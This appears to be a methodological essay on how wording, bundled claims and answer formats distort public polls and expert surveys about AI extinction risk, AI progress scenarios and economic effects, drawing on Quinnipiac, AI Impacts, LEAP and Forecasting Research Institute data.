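Small changes of verb may also affect the results. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported another poll from that period, in which 76 percent of 1,001 registered voters thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The second question was only about whether such a threat was possible. YouGov's 46 percent figure also doesn't show how concern about AI compares with concern about other possible causes of extinction. In its follow-up poll, at least four of these concerned more people than AI did.

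Fewer people agree when pollsters ask about likelihood. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Opinion may have shifted before September, when a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Even so, part of the gap between Jain's 27 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent surely exists because one poll asked about likelihood and the other about concern.

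Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI as one of their two top issues. About 2 percent of all voters thought extinction likely and listed AI, while a quarter thought extinction likely but did not list it. So roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. The difference is surprisingly small, but voters who think extinction likely may still care about it. They may put rent or medical bills first because those problems are already here, or because they doubt that politicians can do anything about AI.

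### What Quinnipiac's headline leaves out

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the 73 percent in its headline. A reader who saw only the headline might conclude that nearly three-quarters of Americans expect AI to escape its makers' control and kill everyone.

The question was how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The question gave no date for the threat. It also left open whether the AI would act on its own or follow someone's orders, so it covers misuse as well as misalignment.

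Quinnipiac separated these two in another question. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even if everyone in that 33 percent was also concerned about human survival, they would make up less than half of the 73 percent who were. Most of the 73 percent therefore did not choose autonomous AI as their greater concern. However, a person who fears both equally has to pick one or give no opinion, and "harm to humanity" can mean much less than extinction.

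Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm. Of the poll's questions, this one comes closest to measuring whether AI is useful now, but it asks people to predict the balance of all AI's effects on them. An accountant who saves an hour a day with AI might still expect more harm than good because of scams and job losses. In August, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that 48 percent of people who used AI daily were worried about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 34 percent expected AI to do them more good than harm and 73 percent were concerned that it could threaten human survival, so at least 7 percent held both views.

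The daily-life question is easy to misreport. Quinnipiac got a similar result of 55 percent in March, and the title of Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) presented it as a prediction of harm, although respondents had been asked to weigh good against harm.

Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Mentioning the slowdown makes the question more informative, because almost anyone would support safety if it had no drawbacks. At least 13 percent of adults must have supported the standards without saying they were concerned about human survival. They may have been thinking of jobs or fraud, or of the companies themselves, since 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

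Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A news story could accurately report either that 77 percent want AI companies to slow down or stop, or that only 30 percent want them to stop.

### Four polls in three weeks

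The table lists Quinnipiac's questions alongside those from polls by CBS News, Politico and AP-NORC, a research centre run by The Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

| Poll | Question (shortened) | Result | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher | Extinction by any route, at any date |
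| Politico | Pause development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue | Policy, joined to present usefulness |
| CBS News, published 18 September | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most do | Misalignment |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast | Opinion of the present pace |
| AP-NORC | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very | Policy |
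| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat | Extinction by any route, at any date |
| Quinnipiac | Which concerns you more, people using AI to do harm or autonomous AI? | 52% people, 33% AI | Misuse against misalignment |
| Quinnipiac | Will AI do more harm or good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good | Overall effect on the respondent |
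| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | 86% yes | Policy |

Respondents to Politico's poll came closest to giving a probability. Seventeen percent called the risk "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent "moderate". But they had to decide for themselves what these words meant. One person might call a 5 percent chance "moderate" and another a 40 percent chance. Some of those who chose "almost certain" may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others only that the danger is almost certainly real.

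The press made the result sound more emotional. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk as afraid, though a person can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) has an even stronger headline, but the article does give the detailed figures, including the 22 percent who saw a very small risk or none.

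Politico's poll found 48 percent support for a halt, while Quinnipiac's found 30 percent two weeks later, most likely because Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown instead. This fits with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. CBS also found that most people worry about AI acting on its own to harm people. This is consistent with Quinnipiac's 33 percent, because someone can worry about autonomous AI but worry more about criminals.

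The AP-NORC figure measures opinions about the pace of AI development, which have little to do with takeoff speed. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Respondents were comparing its pace with the pace they wanted. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could think AI was developing too fast without having a view on whether it will improve itself.

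The 64 percent figure in AP-NORC's poll seems fairly robust. In February, 63 percent had given the equivalent answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), even though 16 percent said they were not sure. In Pew's poll, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, compared with 27 percent in AP-NORC's.

No question in the table covers takeoff speed or whether AI will match skilled people by a given date. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title, found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. That finding compares recent progress with people's earlier expectations. A question about takeoff could be: "Suppose AI could do all the work of the people who now develop it. How long after that would it become far more capable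 than any human?" Many people would probably say they didn't know, and that would be worth reporting.

Pollsters can ask about some of the other claims separately. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults separate questions about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50, the likelihood that AI will become more intelligent than people, and their worry about AI's effects.

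The margin of error doesn't cover any of these problems. AP-NORC's margin of 2.9 points and Politico's of 2.2 describe how far a result might be off because of who happened to be in the sample. They don't account for respondents understanding a question differently from the pollster.

### Asking the same person twice

Many people also change their answer when asked the same question again. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) measured this by asking the same two-choice question twice in a survey, with several similar questions in between. None of the 9,472 people in an earlier study with this design mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

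The questions were mostly about policies and political candidates, and respondents usually had to choose between two options that differed in several respects. This evidence doesn't show exactly how stable answers about AI are. Jenke and King calculated that between 11 and 33 percent of respondents in a 1948 study changed their answer within a month, so the instability does not seem to be new or limited to online surveys.

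A poll's total may stay the same even if a quarter of respondents change their answers, because those who switch from yes to no can balance those who switch the other way. Random answers do more damage when a view is rare. Suppose that each time people answer, they have a 13 percent chance of giving the opposite of their usual view. The chance that two answers differ is then:

2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.23

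This matches the rate that Jenke and King found. If 5 percent of people really hold a view, the share who appear to hold it is:

0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.13 ≈ 0.17

So a view held by one person in twenty could look like the view of one in six. This is a reason not to rely heavily on small groups with extreme opinions, although we can't use the calculation to correct Politico's 17 percent, because that question had more than two answers. In 2023, when three surveys found that 6, 10 and 22 percent of people thought AI was already smarter than humans, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, suggested that an unusually large share of people may give absurd answers to questions about AI.

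Better wording may not make answers more stable. Jenke and King ran four experiments in which they randomly gave people either an old question from a large American election survey or an improved version. One improvement fixed a double-barrelled question. None of the four improvements significantly changed how many people switched answers. Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in how people make decisions.

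Double-barrelled questions are still a problem. If someone says yes both times to the question about weapons and blackmail, a reader can't tell which of the two they had in mind.

### Experiments and comparisons

To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster has to give different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the same sample. Most of the contrasts above are weaker evidence, because the polls also differed in their dates, samples and methods. The same is true of the polls AI Impacts collected in 2023. In one, 33 percent chose slowing AI down over speeding it up or keeping about the same pace. In another, 56 percent agreed with a message in favour of slowing it. In a third, 75 percent thought "unchecked development of AI" a bigger risk than regulation that slows it down. Wording probably explains much of this range, but these polls can't show how much.

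Changes in wording can also create false trends. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which 54 percent said AI would threaten humanity and 31 percent said it would help. The two polls don't show a rise from 54 to 73 percent, because respondents in the earlier poll had to choose between threat and help, while those in 2026 only had to say how concerned they were.

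The 2026 polls show that many people worry about both extinction and present harms, although the "ethicists" in the AI debate sometimes fear that the first worry crowds out the second. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers, so at least six in ten must have given both answers. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, so warnings about extinction had not driven out worry about work.

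People might still have worried even more about present harms if they had heard less about extinction. Only an experiment can test that. It would show a warning about extinction to a randomly chosen group, then compare that group's other worries with everyone else's. An ordinary poll can at least cover present harms and extinction separately. The questionnaire from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) begins with AI programs already in use and gives examples of harm those programs have done, such as biased treatment and flawed recommendations.

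### The case for short, general questions

Simple poll questions are useful for tracking opinion over time, even if they are flawed. If pollsters ask the same question in the same way for years, its faults stay roughly the same, so a change in the answers probably reflects a change in the public. AP-NORC has asked since 2017 whether things in the United States are heading in the right or wrong direction. AP-NORC (2026) reverses the order of the answers for half the sample, so that neither gains from coming first. The share who said "right direction" fell from 54 percent in spring 2021 to 14 percent in June 2022. The public mood had plainly become much worse, although the answers don't show what people were unhappy about.

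Pew's general question about AI has been useful in the same way. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By the following summer, the figure was 52 percent. Long-running questions can also show slower changes. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less positive after improving for two years, and argued that even modest shifts may matter when trust is already low.

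This defence is weaker when the overall figure stays flat. Pew's figure was again 52 percent in June 2026, almost the same as in each of the three previous summers, even though more people now expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Rutgers survey, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans.

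Some pollsters prefer to let people answer in their own words. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* argues that multiple-choice questions reduce people's mixed feelings to a single data point. Slingshot is promoting its own method, and open answers are harder to compare from year to year. A pollster could keep the general question to track the trend, then ask people who say they are concerned what they think will happen and when.

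## How has question wording bundled claims in surveys of experts?

Surveys of AI experts usually ask for a date or a probability instead of a level of concern. When a question joins several claims, even an expert has to decide which of them to answer, and the number they give doesn't show which they chose. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents expected AI to take 69 years longer to master every occupation than to master every task.

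### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023. About 15 percent of the people contacted responded, and all 2,778 respondents had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (published in a journal in October 2025) that the team often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question to see how much the wording mattered.

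A group of 1,714 respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which the survey defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", defined as when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

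Each respondent gave three estimates, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. The table shows those years for the 2023 survey and two earlier rounds with nearly identical questions.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
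| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and carrying them out. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do the surgeon's job too, so the two dates should be close together. Large groups chosen at random should also hold much the same beliefs, so most of the gap between the dates must come from the questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, had already called the two questions "logically similar" and noted that the one about occupations emphasised the consequences for employment.

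Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a ban on AI research could therefore give a later date for occupations, though to move the date by 69 years, they would have to think a very long interruption was quite likely. Respondents also answered the question about occupations after forecasting when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of a job that seems hard to automate, a person may well find full automation more remote.

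Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two further possibilities in the preprint of the paper. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may have assumed, despite the instruction, that employers would have to adopt the machines. In the second case, their answers to a question about capability would include a forecast about diffusion. This is easy to do because the word "occupation" brings to mind hospitals, unions and licensing boards as well as the work itself.

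A job is arguably more than a list of tasks, which might justify a gap of some years, but hardly one of seven decades. Somebody has to decide which tasks to do and take responsibility for the result, but deciding what to do is also a task, and legal responsibility is more a question of adoption than of feasibility.

Another result from the survey suggests that the later date is the outlier. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a steady pace gave a median of 19 years until AI reached human level in their area, which is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations.

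Even the headline date for all tasks, 2047, combines quite different answers to two versions of the question. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they would expect a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success, and their answers put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in roughly 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put it 34 years away, in roughly 2057.

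### A narrower danger with a higher probability

The survey also asked about extinction in several ways. Each respondent saw one of the first three questions in this table, and nearly everyone answered the last.

| Question (shortened) | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
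| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| If high-level machine intelligence exists, will its long-run impact be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The question about control has a higher median than the general question, although it covers less. Human extinction caused by an inability to control AI would count under both questions. The general question also covers other routes, such as a war in which governments deliberately use AI weapons, so its probability should be at least as high. Subtracting the control median from the general median to estimate the risk from those other routes would give minus 5 percent.

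The results are inconsistent as a description of what researchers as a group believe, but no individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when one person rates a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more rose only from 47 to 51 percent, but because it passed one half, the median rose from 5 to 10. The means better reflect the size of the effect, and they differ by 3.2 points. Random assignment alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey found the same pattern, with medians of 5 and 10 percent and means of 15.7 and 20.5 percent.

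The phrase "inability to control" may raise the estimates by giving people a story to imagine. Some respondents may also have assumed that people would lose control, and estimated the chance of disaster in that case. This conditional forecast could reasonably be higher than the answer to the general question. In either case, the results can't be used to work out how much of the danger researchers attribute to misalignment.

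Limiting the question to the next 100 years lowered the mean slightly, as one would expect, but did not change the median.

The last question in the table is harder to reconcile with the general one. It assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction. Both should raise the probability, yet the mean was only 9 percent, probably because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and could raise one only by lowering another.

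The choice of question affects the apparent trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. A journalist could accurately report from these results either that researchers had become much less worried or that their views had hardly changed.

The first three questions also combine two outcomes, extinction and disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that the team added "disempowerment" because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity's future. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Several respondents mentioned other disasters in their written answers. Grace warns that shortening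 the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because people may associate extinction and disempowerment with different causes.

Critics of the survey have more often suspected that worried researchers were more willing to take part. AI Impacts has good answers to this. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95 percent of people who started the survey finished it, and those who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. Even a skewed sample couldn't explain the effects of wording, because the team assigned the different wordings at random.

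### An argument for a fast takeoff, and a forecast of one

The survey's questions about takeoff speed show how agreement with an argument can be mistaken for a forecast. Respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop "could" make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, and the median answer was "about even chance", or 41 to 60 percent.

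Respondents gave lower numbers when they forecast the outcome itself. They gave a median chance of 20 percent that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 10 percent that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions by then. Within 30 years, the medians were 80 and 60 percent.

These answers can all be consistent, because a takeoff that takes four years would fit the argument but exceed the two-year limit. A person may also agree that a loop could have this effect and still doubt that it will. The AI researchers gave roughly even odds that an argument about what could happen was sound, so it would be wrong to report that they gave a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance.

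All these answers date from 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Grace wrote in October 2025 that AI Impacts had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". As of May 2026, they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog.

### Three futures with five forecasts in each

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP partly to replace vague claims about AI with forecasts that researchers can check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three monthly surveys and explained their forecasts in writing.

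Most of LEAP's questions keep claims separate. One question about diffusion asks what share of American working hours generative AI will assist, and the median expert expected 18 percent by 2030. Another, about capability, asks how well AI will do on a set of very hard mathematics problems. For these numerical questions, panellists also give a low and a high forecast, which shows how unsure each person is. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from this uncertainty and half from disagreement between panellists.

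The first survey also had a question about the overall state of AI at the end of 2030. It described three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress), each combining forecasts about research, software, writing, driving and robots. The question was about what AI would be able to do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student but rarely solves a hard problem in a new way. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a full day. It writes respectable short stories, but people still have to rewrite its novels heavily. No car can drive itself everywhere in all conditions. Robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of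 research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario falls between them.

Readers of the report objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. It was the lowest option, so even somebody who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose it. The scenario's household robots were a particular problem because users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not then expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until 2032, although their definition was more demanding. A sceptic's answer could therefore be counted as support for a future the sceptic thought very unlikely.

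Progress may also be uneven. Suppose one panellist expects AI to outperform every programmer by 2030 while robots barely improve, and another expects moderate progress in everything. Both might choose the moderate scenario. Yet only the first expects the ability that matters most for a fast takeoff, because programming is a large part of AI research. The survey's instructions allowed for faster progress in some areas than in others, but panellists had to pick whichever scenario fitted best overall.

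The question also mixes forecasts with opinions about today's AI. Murphy and colleagues summarised the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", while critics thought it described something close to human-level AI. According to one of the report's co-authors, some people even thought AI had already reached that scenario. Two panellists could therefore expect the same systems in 2030 and disagree about how much progress they would represent. The best agent scored 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, which gives some support to those who thought the slow scenario was still well ahead, although the index doesn't directly measure one-day programming jobs.

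The same author, writing in a personal capacity, defended the question mainly by pointing to the words "best matching". A panellist who chose the slow scenario meant only that it was the closest of the three, so the choice also covered slower futures. The author also argued that a survey has to balance brevity against completeness. A separate scenario for every combination of abilities would make the survey much longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tried a version with a section on current abilities, but that also added to the burden on respondents. LEAP's more specific questions were meant to fill in the details.

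This is a reasonable defence of the question as one item in a long survey, but it works less well when the result appears alone, because few readers will know that "slow progress" includes no progress at all. The author accepted that the report should have included the words "best matching" when presenting the results. A later survey of economists used similar scenarios to ask about AI's economic effects.

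### A share of votes is not a probability

The question had another problem, which its authors missed at first. It asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the original report treated their answers as the probability of each scenario. It stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28 percent chance for the slow one.

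Suppose Anna is certain that progress will be moderate but ambiguous, and expects 30 percent of the panel to call it rapid. She answers 30. Ben thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an astonishing leap that every panellist would call rapid, and a 70 percent chance of so little progress that nobody would. His average forecast is:

0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 0 = 30 percent of the panel

Anna and Ben give the same answer, although she thinks rapid progress has no chance and he gives it a 30 percent chance. A person's answer equals the probability they give to rapid progress only under special conditions, for example if they expect the panel to be unanimous and right whatever happens.

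For someone who thinks rapid progress unlikely, the predicted share will often be higher than the probability. Suppose Carla gives it a 10 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best answer is:

0.10 × 80 + 0.90 × 15 = 21.5 percent of the panel

Carla's answer is close to the reported 23 percent, but she gives rapid progress less than half that probability. This doesn't show that the real average was lower than 23 percent, since we don't know what panellists assumed about one another.

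The best answer also depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so a forecaster does best by giving the average of the possible results, as Ben does. If it penalised the size of the error instead, Ben should answer 0, because he thinks it more likely than not that nobody will choose "rapid". Hardly anyone would work this out during a long survey, especially since the question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. The published averages probably mix predicted shares with ordinary probabilities, in unknown proportions.

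The institute had reason to ask about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count how many panellists chose each one and reward accurate forecasters. A panel's verdict may also be more reliable than one stubborn person's. But a single number can't show both what a forecaster expects from AI and what they expect from the panel. It would be better to ask first for the probability of each scenario, then for a forecast of the votes, which the institute can score.

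According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute corrected the report after this criticism, and a blogger called titotal played an important role. The report now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This correction makes the description accurate, but it can't recover the probabilities panellists had in mind.

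The institute argued that the mistake did not greatly affect its main findings, each of which rested on several kinds of evidence. This seems fair, since the report covered 18 questions and many had clear numerical answers. But the scenario question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and people are more likely to repeat a "23 percent chance of rapid progress" than a forecast of electricity use.

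### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

People can also give very different probabilities for the same event when the answer format changes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of global disasters. The institute separately surveyed 912 college graduates who were not experts on AI.

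The graduates first answered in percent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median answers were:

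| Event by 2100 | In percent | As "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. A government that multiplied the risk of extinction from any cause by a world population of eight billion would get 400 million expected deaths from the answer in percent, and about 530 from the other answer. Preventing extinction would be one of the most urgent tasks in the world if the first number were right, while the second is smaller than the death toll of many single accidents.

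The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. In comments on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), some readers blamed the very unlikely examples. Others thought the format itself mattered, because people mostly see percentages in the middle of the range, as in election forecasts, and see odds like "1 in a million" for lotteries. One in a thousand sounds more alarming than 0.1 percent, although they are equal. One reader suggested separating the two effects by showing some people the lightning and president examples as percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with likelier examples, such as rolling a five with a die.

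Neither answer is clearly the graduates' real opinion. Percentages may lead people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, even for something they consider almost impossible. But the examples of rare events may have pulled the other answers down just as artificially, and the median of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to the example about becoming president. That median would also mean that human extinction by 2100 is 50 times less likely than a given person's death by lightning, which many of the same people might reject if someone put it to them that way. The institute noted in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them.

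The result is a reason for caution about surveys of experts, but it doesn't show that experts would change their answers as much. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and mathematical training may make them somewhat less susceptible. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts because most already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters because they are used to working with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter a lot. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. If the other format lowered that estimate by a factor of only 1,000, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

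AI Impacts gives several reasons to think its own median of 5 percent doesn't reflect respondents clumsily expressing a tiny chance. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny chance. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and had presumably come across other very unlikely events, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

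The first two points are good evidence against simple rounding, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a researcher with no number in mind lets the format suggest one. The third has another explanation, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. AI Impacts has a stronger argument when it points out that the huge drop had, as far as it knew, appeared in only one study, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate.

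A figure such as "AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction" is incomplete without the question and the answer format. Comparing answers to the same question in the same format is safer. In the tournament, for example, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction caused by AI, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure. Both groups answered in percent, so the format alone can't easily explain the gap, even if both numbers are far too high or too low.

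## Where do experts disagree when capability and its effects are forecast separately?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction caused by AI than AI experts did. They may have expected weaker AI, or expected the same AI to do less damage, and we can't tell which from a single probability. To find out, researchers can describe a level of AI and ask both groups how likely it is and what would follow if it arrived.

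Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separate forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of its effects on the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They argue that debates about AI and the economy often combine three questions: whether AI's capabilities will advance, how that would affect growth, jobs and inequality, and which policies would be best.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who took part were a small share, unusually willing to complete a long survey. The participating economists were less experienced and more often European than those invited, and the researchers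 weighted their answers to correct for this.

### Modest growth from very capable AI

Respondents considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios are much like LEAP's and describe AI's abilities, not its adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match, not the share of the panel that would choose it.

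On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. AI experts were only slightly more optimistic than economists about AI's abilities, giving moderate or rapid progress a combined 62 percent, compared with 61 percent among economists.

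Respondents then forecast economic growth both on their own view of what AI would do and assuming each scenario. The table shows their median forecasts of annual growth in real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the country produces. Real GDP grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | If slow | If moderate | If rapid | 2045–49, overall | If rapid |
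|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

It may seem odd that economists expect substantial progress in AI but almost normal growth. Their answers fit together, though. Weighting the economists' forecast for each scenario by its average probability gives:

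0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

The overall forecast is low mainly because economists expect even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth. Even so, the economy would be 25 percent larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. If progress is rapid, they also expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from 62 percent now. They attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million people, to AI.

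According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary of the survey, economists expected growth to be held back by slow diffusion of AI, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Some of them doubted that GDP would still be a meaningful measure after such changes.

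The survey page may also have lowered the forecasts, because it prominently displayed past growth rates. Karger and colleagues think respondents may have stayed too close to those rates. If so, respondents actually expected a larger gap between the scenarios than the table shows.

### Cunningham's claim that the dispute is about AI

Tom Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI, concluded in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI's capabilities would improve, and much less over how quickly AI would spread or how well it could replace human work.

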